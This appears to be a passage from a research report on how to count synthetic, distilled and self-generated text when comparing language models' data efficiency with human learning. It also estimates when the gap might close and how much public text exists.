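It was easier to compare a model's training text with what a person has heard and read when people wrote all of the training text. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) states that virtually all frontier language models now train on some model-generated text. When a developer replaces scarce human text with generated text, how data-efficient the model looks can depend on whether the generated text counts as training data.

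It helps to ask where the information in the generated text comes from. Suppose a model has learned only from a collection of human text, D, and then writes new text, S. If W stands for the facts about the world that a reader might want to learn, then

$$I(W;S) \le I(W;D)$$

where I(W;S) is the amount of information that S carries about W. This is the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Rewriting a collection can't add facts that the collection lacked. It can still help a learner, because a network doesn't extract everything from a text in one reading, and a new version may make some of the content easier to learn.

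The inequality doesn't limit text from an outside model, which may pass on facts from its own training data. It doesn't limit practice with a checker either, because the checker adds information about which attempts were right.

### Text a model makes from its own training set

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, tested how much a model can gain by rewriting its own training data. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a fixed collection of web pages and searched it for pairs of similar documents. They trained the model further to write one document of a pair when given the other, then used it to generate new documents from the whole collection. Given a review of coffee houses in San Diego, for example, it wrote an essay about espresso machines and a piece comparing the city's coffee scene with New York's. They then trained a new model from scratch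 on the real and generated text together.

In the smaller of two experiments, every model trained on 200 billion tokens, counting repeats. The baseline read 10 billion tokens of real text twenty times and averaged 47.7% on six question-answering tests. A model that read the same real text 12.5 times, plus 75 billion generated tokens once, averaged 50.0%. A model trained on 200 billion different real tokens averaged 53.2%. The generated text therefore gave 42% of the benefit of twenty times as much real text.

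That percentage allows a rough estimate of a data multiplier. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the amount of unique text, the generated documents helped as much as having 3.5 times as much real text. This estimate is probably too high, because the first few repetitions of a text are nearly as good as new text. Adjusting for this with Muennighoff and colleagues' formula lowers the multiplier to about 1.7 (own arithmetic).

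The larger experiment used 50 billion real tokens and 125 billion generated ones, repeated to make a trillion tokens of training. The generated text again gave about half the benefit of more real text on the question-answering tests, but only about a sixth on predicting ordinary web text. Yang and colleagues describe the comparison model as having twenty times as much data as the baseline, but it had only 482 billion different tokens, or 9.6 times as many. They argue that this hardly matters, because in a smaller test, training twice on 200 billion tokens worked about as well as training once on 400 billion different ones.

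An automated check also found factual errors in 15.1% of the generated documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. The experiment was not completely closed, because the team found similar documents with an outside model that had learned from other text, as noted in a LessWrong essay that Byrnes disputes.

### Text rephrased by an outside model

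A developer can also ask an existing model to turn web pages into clearer versions, summaries or exercises. The rephrased page keeps its original subject, but the existing model may add an explanation, fix a mistake or leave out the least useful part. It learned how to make these changes from its own training data.

Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 result from DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, in which text generated by a teacher model was up to seven times as effective as real text. Even if that gain held on every test, it would come from better text, like the gains from filtering, rather than from a better learner.

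Restating text can also help when every word counts against a limit. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to BabyLM's Strict-Small track developed by Qiushi Engine, an automated research system. Short restatements leave room for other text within the track's limits on dataset size and total words read during training, though they can lose the clues that connect one fact to another.

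The system's first model, which combined restatements with several other changes, scored 42.02 overall. A refined version scored 42.25, the highest on the public leaderboard on 8 September 2026, when the best entry from another team scored 41.80. These margins are small, and the scores don't separate the effect of restating from that of the other changes. In separate experiments, restating a text led models to use context differently than repeating it exactly did, so a restatement is more than another pass through the original.

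### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In the strictest form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as the Slowrun networks did from their predecessors. With the vocabulary that Yang, Zhang and colleagues used, that would be 49,152 probabilities at each position. The student can train on the same text with or without these probabilities, so the token count can be the same in both cases.

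Suppose a teacher model trains on 15 trillion tokens and its student model matches it after training on a further trillion. The data multiplier is 15 if only the student's text counts, but 15/16, or slightly less than one, if the teacher's text counts as well.

Developers face the same choice when they budget for computation. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) calculates the best amounts of training text for teachers and for students of eight sizes, under different assumptions about which computation to count. The best case counts none of the teacher's computation. The other cases count the computation used to train the teacher, to run it, or both. In every case, the best amount of student text grows with the computing budget, much as in ordinary training.

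As the compute budget grows, training the teacher takes up a smaller share of it, because the student processes so much text that its own training uses most of the compute. The share used to run the teacher doesn't shrink in the same way, because the teacher has to process the text that the student learns from.

Distillation is also limited as a way to close the gap, because a student's gains quickly level off at the teacher's own performance, according to Yang and colleagues. A developer that already has the best model has no better teacher to use. It could distil an ensemble of its own models, as Kim and colleagues did, but all the information would still come from the original text.

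### Practice attempts that a checker approves

In reinforcement learning with checked answers, a model writes many attempts at a problem and a program tests each one, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known solution or running the code. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. The model writes all the text it learns from, but people usually supply the problem and a way to check the answers.

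Counting tokens is especially misleading here, because the model generates a lot of text to learn a little about which text is good. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information. If a model makes 1,000 attempts of 5,000 tokens each, it writes 5 million tokens and receives at most 1,000 bits from the checker, the size of about 26 tokens of plain text. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the verdicts are more predictable and carry about 81 bits, the size of about two tokens (own arithmetic with invented inputs).

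In games, both the amount of training and the resulting skill can be measured. According to the LessWrong essay, AlphaStar, a system for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated about 18 years' worth of human games, then played against itself for 13,300 years of game time to reach Grandmaster level. Its training data therefore totals about 18 years if only human games count, or about 13,300 years, roughly 740 times as much, if practice counts too. A person can become competitive at the game in well under a year, but almost all of that time is practice. Counting the person's practice but not the machine's would make the gap look far too small.

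### Sequences with no human text at all

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that changes in steps, with one shared rule setting each cell's next state based on its neighbours. Lee, Han and colleagues trained language models on sequences of these grids before giving them any text, in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026). The grids were 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states, and a small network with random parameters produced a new rule for each sequence. To remove patterns that were too simple, they kept only sequences that a standard compression program could not shrink below half their size. Each block of four cells became one token. To predict the next grid, a model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids.

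The models trained on 164 million automaton tokens and then on ordinary text. A 3-billion-parameter model ended with 6% lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) than one trained only on text. It also reached the text-only model's final perplexity with 1.6 times fewer tokens. Counting the automaton tokens barely changes this multiplier, because they amount to less than 0.2% of the 98 billion tokens of text. Starting with automata also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

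*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* suggests that much of this advantage may come from a weak baseline. It reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity with the original settings. When the vectors that represent tokens started from much smaller random values, both models improved, but the one trained only on text improved more and caught up. With a fixed amount of computation, training repeatedly on 100 million tokens of real text worked better than using part of that computation on automata or any other artificial sequences. The models also lost what they had learned from the artificial sequences once training moved on to text.

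Even with better starting values, automaton training still helped in one setting, when it was extra computation on top of a full budget of 50 million or 100 million tokens of text. The advantage disappeared by a billion tokens. The smaller budgets are close to what a child hears, so general practice at finding patterns may help most when a learner has little language to learn from. That would fit the idea that evolution gave people useful expectations about structure, although the automata don't resemble anything evolution is known to have supplied.

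*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), an entry to this year's BabyLM challenge, extends the idea to artificial grammars, music and protein sequences, with random numbers as a control. These sequences contain no human language, so they clearly don't add to a count of human text, but the network still has to process them.

### One ledger and three totals

Suppose a model trains on 1 trillion tokens of human text and 4 trillion tokens of a teacher model's rephrasings of that text. The teacher had trained on 15 trillion other tokens. The next table shows each possible total divided by the language exposure of the well-read twenty-year-old (533 million tokens) and by that of Patel's adult (200 million). The ratios are this report's own calculations.

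| What counts | Total | Multiple of the well-read twenty-year-old | Multiple of Patel's adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text the model saw directly | 1 trillion | 1,900 | 5,000 |
| All text the model processed | 5 trillion | 9,400 | 25,000 |
| All text the model processed, plus the teacher's training text | 20 trillion | 37,500 | 100,000 |

The model is the same in every row. For the well-read twenty-year-old, the gap is 10.9 doublings of data efficiency by the first count and 15.2 by the last. A projection that switched between these counts could therefore gain or lose more than four doublings without any change in how well machines learn.

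Published token totals usually correspond to the middle row. Qwen3's 36 trillion, for instance, covers everything in its pretraining set, including text that other models generated. If developers have been replacing human text with rephrased text, these totals overstate how much human text the newest models were trained on, and they leave out the text that the teacher models were trained on.

The total of 20 trillion tokens also counts some information twice, because the teacher made the 4 trillion rephrased tokens from the model's 1 trillion human tokens, using what it had learned from its own 15 trillion. Leaving out the rephrased tokens gives 16 trillion tokens of human text, which is 30,000 times the well-read twenty-year-old's exposure. If the teacher's training set already included the model's 1 trillion human tokens, the human text comes to 15 trillion.

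If a count includes the data that trained the machine's teacher, a fair comparison must also include what the person's teachers took in. Suppose the twenty-year-old learned from 1,000 parents, teachers and authors who had each taken in 533 million tokens, with no overlap. Adding their tokens to hers would raise the human total to about 534 billion, and the ratio in the last row would fall from 37,500 to 37 (own arithmetic with invented inputs). The real overlap would be large, so the ratio would not fall this far.

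### How BabyLM counts generated text

The organisers of BabyLM have changed their rules on these questions several times. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) barred pretrained helper models from the two text tracks. In a separate Loose track, entrants could use unlimited generated text if the model that produced it met the same limits. In April 2023 the organisers relaxed the Loose track's rules to allow outside software, but counted any language it had been trained on towards the limit of 100 million words.

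*The 2nd BabyLM Challenge* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) let entrants produce their own 100 million words of training text in any legal way, including distillation. Extra generated words were exempt from the limit only in what the organisers called a closed system, where the text used to train the generating models counted towards it. For example, an entrant could train two models on half of the permitted text each, have them generate more, and train a third model on the original and generated text together.

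*BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a track in which an approved outside model could act as a teacher. The words the teacher generated counted as training data when the student trained on them, but the text the teacher had trained on did not. The student had no access to the teacher's parameters, internal states or probabilities. This year's rules extend this arrangement to both text tracks and allow a student to learn from a teacher's probabilities only if the teacher's training words count as well.

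| Year | Outside models | Generated text | Repeated reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Barred from the text tracks; their training text counted in the Loose track | Free in the Loose track if from a model within the limits | Unlimited |
| 2024 | Allowed, but their training text counted | Extra text free only in a closed system | Unlimited |
| 2025 | Approved teachers allowed in the interaction track | A teacher's words counted | About ten passes |
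| 2026 | Approved teachers allowed in all text tracks | A teacher's words count | About ten passes |

The current rules count the text a teacher model gives the student but not the text the teacher was trained on, roughly as people count the words a child hears but not what the parent has read. The student can therefore benefit indirectly from a great deal of uncounted data. In one of the 2025 baselines, the student completed unfinished passages from the BabyLM text, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model corrected the completions, and the student trained on the corrected passages. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 117,000 times the student's entire word limit (own arithmetic). A good score in this setup would show that a small amount of text can be enough if a teacher trained on far more text helps to write it, but not that a small amount is enough to produce the first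 capable teacher.

Generated conversation can also differ from what children hear. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* compared machine-written child-adult dialogues with recordings of real ones. The vocabulary matched well, but the generated sentences were far too tidy, with few of the fragments common in real speech. In a pilot study, training a 4-billion-parameter model on real dialogues brought its output closer to the pattern of real speech.

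### Is mental rehearsal a form of synthetic data?

People also learn from experience they produce themselves, by going over a conversation or imagining how a plan might fail. In 2023 BabyLM's organisers cited evidence of memory replay as one reason for not counting repeated passes over the training text. In 2025 they introduced the limit of ten passes, arguing that memories might add to learning but that a child was unlikely to be exposed to every sentence tens or hundreds of times. If human rehearsal is the counterpart of synthetic data, counting a model's generated text but not a person's rehearsal exaggerates the gap in data efficiency between them.

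The LessWrong essay argues that people probably do learn this way. On this view, the brain builds a model of the world and practises inside it, which turns a few real experiences into many imagined ones. The essay cites two machine systems that gain a lot from the same kind of practice. EfficientZero V2 played each of a set of Atari games for 100,000 steps, or about two hours. It planned ahead with a learned model of each game and re-analysed old experience, and its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline. It still did badly on some games that require long exploration.

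The other system, Dreamer 4, learned a simulator of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised only inside the simulator. It became the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the real game, and it did much better than earlier methods that used 100 times as much data.

Byrnes objects that imagined practice should still count as practice. AlphaZero learned chess and similar board games from 40 million games against itself. Even if it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate the other 39,999,900 internally, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million games a very important fact about how it learns. He accepts that replay is useful to a developer with plenty of computation and little data, but thinks it is largely irrelevant to comparing people with machines.

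His other objection is that someone replaying a memory is not paying attention to anything else, so rehearsal takes the place of new experience and doesn't add to the total. Another commenter asked whether most human simulation could be unconscious and run orders of magnitude faster than real life. Byrnes replied that he did not find this plausible, but did not explain why in the discussion.

The disagreement depends largely on how fast people rehearse or replay language. A person who silently rehearsed language at 150 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would get through about 1.4 billion tokens in twenty years. Added to the well-read twenty-year-old's 533 million, that makes 1.9 billion, which would shrink any gap by a factor of 3.6. Unconscious replay during eight hours of sleep a night would have to run at about 24,000 tokens a second, or 7,000 times the pace of speech, to reach the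 5 trillion tokens in the ledger (own arithmetic). Conscious rehearsal therefore explains little of the gap, as Byrnes says, and unconscious replay would need to be extremely fast to explain most of it.

Tokens may be the wrong unit for imagination, though. The same commenter noted that people plan in steps of very different lengths. They can imagine taking a train across the country without imagining every movement, so a few seconds of thought could stand in for hours of experience. Nobody in the discussion offered a measurement of how much people learn this way.

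The commenter also pointed out that a model learning to code has less need for imagination, because running a program usually takes less compute and is more accurate than predicting what it would do. People learning to drive and robots that could break something don't have that option.

### Which count suits which question?

The best way to compare how well a model and a person learn is to count all the different text each took in, whoever wrote it. In the ledger, that count is 5 trillion tokens for the model. A rephrased web page should count towards a model's total, just as a parent's simplified version of a story counts towards a child's. The text that teachers read should stay out of both totals, but researchers should say when a model had a teacher, and should list repeated passes separately, as BabyLM does with its two limits. Even this count makes a model that learned from a teacher's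 probabilities look like a better learner than it is, so a fair comparison needs a model trained without them.

Other questions call for other totals:

| Question | What to count | Total in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| How much human text must a developer collect if it already has the teacher? | Human text the model sees directly | 1 trillion |
| How much human text does the whole method depend on? | All distinct human text, including the teacher's | 16 trillion |
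| How much text did both networks process in training? | Everything the model and the teacher trained on | 20 trillion |

The 16 trillion figure is the right one for judging whether developers know how to build a capable model from a human amount of text, because a method that relies on an existing model trained on far more text still needs that model's data. The 20 trillion figure is a starting point for estimating total computation, which also depends on the size of each network and how much computation it takes to generate the rephrased text.

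For reinforcement learning, the count should include every attempt, including those in simulation, if the aim is to compare how people and machines improve with practice. If the aim is to know whether a machine can learn a job where mistakes can do serious damage, such as driving, only real-world attempts should count, however much the machine practises in simulation.

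## When do the trends reach human data efficiency?

If the data requirement keeps falling by the same factor r every year, the number of years until a gap of G closes is

$$t = \frac{\log G}{\log r}$$

The next table is this report's own calculation. It gives the number of years, counted from late 2026, needed to close gaps of three sizes at four yearly rates of improvement.

| Gap | 1.11 a year | 1.26 a year | 1.73 a year | 3 a year (a compute gain misread as a data gain) |
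|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66 | 30 | 13 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 110 | 50 | 21 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 132 | 60 | 25 | 13 |

The rates of 1.11, 1.26 and 1.73 are square roots of yearly compute gains, following the rule for compute-optimal training. The 1.11 comes from a compute gain of 1.24, which Patel and Han measured for better model recipes in their Dwarkesh Podcast article. The 1.26 comes from a gain of about 1.6. Patel and Han measured 1.57 when recipes and training text improved together, and Gundlach estimated 1.6 from the NanoGPT speedrun, where the text stayed the same. The 1.73 comes from a gain of 3, Epoch AI's rounded figure for the study by Ho and colleagues.

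The last column shows the waits if someone mistakes that compute gain of 3 for a data gain. The logarithm of √3 is half the logarithm of 3, so this error cuts every wait in half.

Kimi K2's training text is roughly 100,000 times what BabyLM's thirteen-year-old has heard. That gap would close around 2047 if it shrank by a factor of 1.73 a year, around 2076 at 1.26 and after 2130 at 1.11. The 2047 date is the weakest evidence about learning, because the fit by Ho and colleagues mixes better algorithms with better text. The speedrun's model size is nearly constant, so it is defensible to treat its factor of 1.6 directly as a data gain, which gives a wait of about 24 years. On these trends, improvements in the learner alone would close the gap somewhere between the early 2050s and the 2130s.

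### Which input moves the date most?

The wait depends far more on the rate than on the gap. Raising the gap from 1,000 to a million, the whole range of published estimates, only doubles the wait, while raising the rate from 1.11 to 1.73 cuts it to less than a fifth. Using the middle estimate of the gap, 30,000, instead of 100,000 would shorten the wait by about a tenth.

Small errors in the rate change the estimated date most when the rate is close to one. For a gap of 100,000, raising the rate from 1.11 to 1.16 closes the gap 33 years sooner, while raising it from 1.73 to 1.78 closes it one year sooner. Patel and Han's figure for recipes has an error range of 1.19 to 1.29 (one standard deviation), which alone gives a range of 90 to 132 years for the wait. They expect the true uncertainty to be larger because they could tune each recipe only a little.

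The higher compute estimates are even less certain. After an update to the data, Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year for the estimate by Ho and colleagues. By the square-root rule, a gap of 100,000 times would then take 6 to 57 years to close (own arithmetic). The essay also lists estimates as high as 20 times a year, which would close the gap in about eight years.

There are good reasons not to use the fastest figures here. A tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not very different, according to the Epoch AI essay. Distillation can also inflate the rate. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the computation, but counting that as a thirtyfold gain leaves out the computation used to train the teacher.

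### What if progress levels off?

The formula assumes that progress can continue for as long as it takes. If the trend levels off after a hundredfold gain, a 100,000-fold gap shrinks only to a thousandfold one, whatever the yearly rate. A faster rate would only reach that limit sooner, after about 8 years at 1.73-fold a year compared with 44 years at 1.11-fold (own arithmetic).

A ceiling can also arise from a gradual slowdown. Suppose that progress, measured as log r, loses a fixed share q of its pace every year. The yearly gains then add up to a finite total, and the ceiling C is given by

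$$\log C = \frac{\log r}{q}$$

If the pace falls by 5% a year, a trend that starts at 1.26 times a year levels off at a 100-fold gain. One that starts at 1.73 times a year levels off at about 58,000-fold. It would close a 1,000-fold gap in 19 years, instead of 13 at a constant pace, but would never close a 100,000-fold gap (own arithmetic).

Such a slowdown would be very hard to notice early. After three years, the total gain would be 4.8 under the slowing trend and 5.2 under the steady one. None of the measurements behind the table is precise enough to tell these apart.

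One-off savings shorten the wait by a fixed number of years. An unlimited network would need about a seventh as much data as a compute-optimal one, which is equivalent to less than 4 years of progress if data efficiency improves 1.73-fold a year, or about 19 years if it improves 1.11-fold a year (own arithmetic).

### Who has forecast a date?

Published forecasts of human-level data efficiency are scarce, and the few that come close have very different ideas of success.

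The clearest date comes from Ilya Sutskever, who helped create GPT-3 and later co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said it would take 5 to 20 years, or until 2030 to 2045, to build a system that can learn as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result. He didn't propose a test, so it is unclear, for example, whether he would count a model that learned to drive in ten hours after pretraining on trillions of tokens.

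Closing a 100,000-fold gap in twenty years, the late end of Sutskever's range, would require data efficiency to improve by a factor of 1.78 a year, slightly more than the 1.73 in the table derived from Ho and colleagues. Closing it in five years would require a tenfold improvement every year (own arithmetic). The early end of his range therefore requires much faster progress than the trend, which is consistent with his expectation of a new method.

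*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, gives a much earlier date. Its AI systems enter 2027 about as data-efficient as those of early 2025 and overtake people by the end of the year, with automated researchers doing most of the work. For a 100,000-fold gap, that would mean fitting 21 to 110 years of progress, at the rates in the table, into one year. The scenario quantifies the gap only in terms of compute. In September 2027, its best agent is still about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the human brain. The writers considered stating this in terms of data efficiency but had trouble settling on a definition. They also call predicting how superhuman AI in 2027 would go "an impossible task".

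Forecasting platforms have asked narrower questions. For Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 31 forecasters put a 65% chance on "high-impact research" appearing before 2026 that would reduce the data needed for pretraining. An influential paper could halve the data requirement and still leave almost the entire gap to human data efficiency.

Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #2*, a small prediction market, defines human-level much more carefully. An algorithm must reach average human performance with the same number of frames, games or hours of play. Traders forecast how many years it will take to get from this result on Atari, Minecraft, chess, Go and StarCraft II to the same result on nearly all big-budget video games. Among other things, the algorithm must finish at least 90% of those games no more slowly than the average player. Traders expected 1.6 years, but the market has no date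 for the starting point.

The rules of the Manifold market allow pretraining on anything except footage of the games themselves, and let the algorithm read any guide that human players can read. A model pretrained on trillions of tokens could therefore qualify. The test is a reasonable way to compare how a person and a machine learn a new game, but passing it would not narrow the gap in total training data. A related market gave a 47% chance that in 2028 an AI will play randomly selected computer games at human level without any practice. Success there might come entirely from what the model learned in pretraining, so it would not necessarily show extreme data efficiency.

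Expert surveys have the same limitation. The tasks in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, described in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, included recognising a new object after seeing one labelled picture and decoding an unknown language from something like the Rosetta Stone. Respondents forecast that machines would manage the language task by 2032. These tasks test learning from very little new data, but a machine could do them all after pretraining on thousands of times more data than a person receives in childhood.

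The organisers of the Slowrun forecast a hundredfold data multiplier for 2026, but even the low estimate of the gap between machine and human data efficiency is a thousandfold.

### Could a new learning method break the trend?

Sutskever argues that there is a principle of learning that machines don't yet use. He concedes that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, because their ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have had the same effect. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, he reasons, they probably have a better way of learning, and people are proof that it is possible.

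The argument is suggestive, but mathematics and programming rely on older abilities. A student learning to program uses language, planning and a sense of cause and effect, all of which evolution could have helped shape. Experiments by Dubey and colleagues showed how much people depend on general expectations even in a game they had never seen. So we can't tell just from how fast people learn a recent skill whether they have a better learning method or a better starting point.

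Sutskever suggests that machines may lack, for example, a robust value function, an internal sense of how well things are going. A teenager learning to drive notices a bad turn at once, without waiting for the instructor to comment. But Sutskever also says that a machine without a value function could do everything it could do with one, only more slowly, and he considers poor generalisation the more fundamental problem. He says he has opinions about the missing principle but that circumstances make it hard to discuss them in detail, so outsiders have nothing to test. He also has a commercial interest in the claim, since his company had raised $3 billion to pursue such ideas.

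Albert Gu, of Carnegie Mellon University and the company Cartesia AI, makes a similar argument from human learning in *More learning, less data*. He thinks some learning algorithm, training objective, network design or combination of these must be able to learn from less data than current models do. Patel reaches the same conclusion from the scaling law, under which enlarging today's networks saves little data. Gu suspects the answer involves forming more abstract concepts and filtering out noise. He hoped for major progress within a year but did not forecast when machines would match people.

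The human example shows that the gap can close, but not when. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers, the largest change of method in the recent record, reduced the computation needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 352, which equals a factor of about 19 in data by the square-root rule. Closing a gap of 100,000 would take about four advances of that size, and closing a gap of 1,000 would take two or three (own arithmetic). There has been one since 2012. A method that captured whatever makes people efficient might bring a much larger gain than the transformer did, but the size of past advances would not help predict that gain.

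Sutskever thinks researchers could find such a method without enormous resources. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. He thinks the field now has more companies than ideas. But human nerve cells may do more computing than people think, which would make the method harder to reproduce.

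Sequoia Capital's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* describes a laboratory that intends to search in this way. The laboratory plans to make many research bets that each have a low chance of working, including some that could take five to ten years. Sequoia invested in the laboratory, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence that the bets will succeed. But the timescale suggests that a new method may take years to find and more years to scale up.

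A real break should be visible in the shape of the scaling law. If a new method has a higher data exponent than the old one, its data multiplier grows with the size of the training set. With the same floor E for both methods, and with the old method's constants marked 1 and the new one's marked 2, setting their data terms equal gives

$$\frac{D_1}{D_2} = \left(\frac{B_1}{B_2}\right)^{1/b_1} D_2^{\,b_2/b_1 - 1}$$

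If the exponent rose from 0.366 to 0.45, every tenfold increase in the new method's training text would raise the multiplier by a factor of 1.7 (own arithmetic). Independent teams would need to find this growth when comparing the method with a well-tuned transformer trained on the same text, over several orders of magnitude of training text, and on tests of understanding as well as loss. A constant multiplier of three on a small dataset, even if well supported, would look like the ordinary progress already in the table.

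### Could automated research break it?

The trends could also break if AI systems do the research. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says the labs plan to automate AI research first, using as much data as that takes, and then have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. He leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently can solve the remaining research problems.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) makes the fullest case that AI systems can do the research needed to match human data efficiency. Its scenario starts when a company's AI systems, working without people, would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would without modern AI. Those systems would still learn less efficiently than people, but would make up for it with speed, numbers and knowledge. Together, people and AI might then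 contribute about ten times as much as people alone. The essay expects progress to accelerate from there, and AI to match or beat human data efficiency by the end of the process.

The essay describes four ways to reach human data efficiency: better algorithms for training from scratch, better learning from material in a prompt, synthetic data, and a new paradigm found by searching many approaches at once. It treats the first as uncertain because it is unclear how much the data efficiency of language-model training has improved so far. It presents learning from prompts as more promising because models already need far fewer examples there, but predicts that they will have to work in the prompt with their own internal representations instead of words.

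Forethought measures success by the amount of real-world data a system needs to learn a job, not counting pretraining text or practice in simulation. This suits the essay's aim of working out how quickly AI could take over most jobs, but a system could pass this test even if its training method still used a hundred thousand times more text than a person does.

The essay argues that a learning method developed on digital tasks would work elsewhere, because learning methods transfer well even though trained networks don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method produced networks that mastered each game, and the transformer spread from text to images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna but also works for physics. These examples are all successes, so they show that learning methods can transfer but not how often they fail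 to.

If automated research fitted ten years of progress into one, a 1.26-fold yearly gain would become 10-fold, but a 1.11-fold gain would become only 2.8-fold (own arithmetic). At 2.8-fold a year, closing a 100,000-fold gap would still take 11 years. Closing it quickly would therefore require the acceleration to continue, or the automated researchers to find a method that departs from the current trend.

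Whether it would continue depends on the returns to research. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies compute efficiency by 2^k. If k is above one, better software supports enough additional AI research to produce the next improvement faster, and progress accelerates. If k is below one, progress fizzles out. According to Epoch AI's essay, published estimates of k range from below one to above one. A faster estimate of past software progress would raise them, but k should be lower if some of that progress came from training larger models rather than from research. The essay's author considers an explosion less likely than he did before looking into the question, and gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in compute efficiency within a year. By the square-root rule, that would correspond to only about a 320-fold improvement in data efficiency (own arithmetic).

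Automated research could also raise test scores quickly by finding better training text, without making models better learners. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that many past improvements in training text are the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different collections and seeing which does best.

The best evidence of a break in the trend would come from contests that fix both the text and the computation. An automated research system already leads BabyLM's smallest track, but by less than half a point over the best entry from another team. The case for a break would be far stronger if such systems kept multiplying data efficiency there several times faster than human researchers do, and if their methods also worked on much larger training sets. Forethought also suggests developing a learning method on some digital tasks, such as mathematics and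 coding, and then testing how quickly it learns very different ones, such as using specialised accounting software.

### Why might progress slow down instead?

The gains from better text can run out. Most of the collections in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same web archive, and Patel and Han describe better selection as using up a finite stock. If better selection stopped helping, the joint compute gain of 1.57 a year would fall towards the 1.24 from recipes alone. In the table, the time needed to close a gap of 100,000 would rise from about 50 years to 110.

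Growth in computation may also account for part of the trend, since the transformer's advantage increased as training runs got larger. Forethought considers a case in which algorithms would improve only half as fast if training computation stopped growing. That would double every wait in the table. Forethought accepts that this bottleneck could plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion, but classes it as a shortage of computation, not data.

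Many improvements also look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI and is cited in Epoch AI's essay. Researchers therefore need expensive experiments to find out which ideas work at large scale, and automated researchers would need them too.

AI systems that invent new methods would also face what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models have learned the transformer well because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. No such material would exist for a new technique, so a model that learns poorly from a few documents would not learn it well. Developers could spend resources generating practice material. Data quality poses a similar problem, since developers now improve it largely by drawing on human experts and existing software, and would have to create anything better from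 scratch. Forethought expects the two problems together to at most double the length of an intelligence explosion, though this is a judgement not based on measurement. The paradigm tax would be largest early on, before anyone had solved data efficiency.

Finally, few people have worked on the problem directly. Gu says the field has long known about the gap but ignored it because scaling worked so well. Sequoia Capital worries that scaling work is drawing talent away from doctoral programmes and fundamental research, which could delay the discoveries needed for a break from the trend. But the neglect could also mean that easy improvements remain to be found. The Slowrun's rapid early gains are consistent with this, as is the sharp slowdown after entrants had used the obvious improvements.

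## Would the gap close before human text runs out?

On the measured trends, the gap would not close before human text runs out. Even if data efficiency improved 1.73-fold every year, a thousandfold gap would take about 13 years to close. Forecasters at Epoch AI expect training runs to use the whole usable stock of public human text by about 2032 at the latest. An improvement much smaller than a thousandfold could still delay that point, because developers only have to offset the growth in their demand for text.

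### How much public text is there?

The most detailed estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, heavily revised in 2024). To estimate the size of the searchable web, they chose 100 words, measured how often each appears in a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, which was their median estimate (95% interval: 100 billion to 1.2 trillion). Using averages of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, they estimated a total of 510 trillion tokens (130 trillion to 2,100 trillion).

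As a check, they also estimated how much people write. Internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and the total for all years so far is about 3,100 trillion. That total includes closed platforms such as Facebook, so it is an upper limit for the searchable web.

Much of this text is too poor to use. Based on filtering experiments, the team judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of web text after removing duplicates. They then multiplied the remainder by roughly three to five, because models can usefully train on the same text several times, and this largely cancels out the first adjustment. In a summary of the revision, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A training run that used all of it might make four passes over 75 trillion different tokens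 (own arithmetic).

FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion English tokens filtered from Common Crawl, provides a rough test of the quality adjustment. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl contains 130 trillion tokens in all languages, and about 45% of its pages are in English. FineWeb therefore contains roughly a quarter of the English text (own arithmetic), well within the adjustment's range of 10% to 40%.

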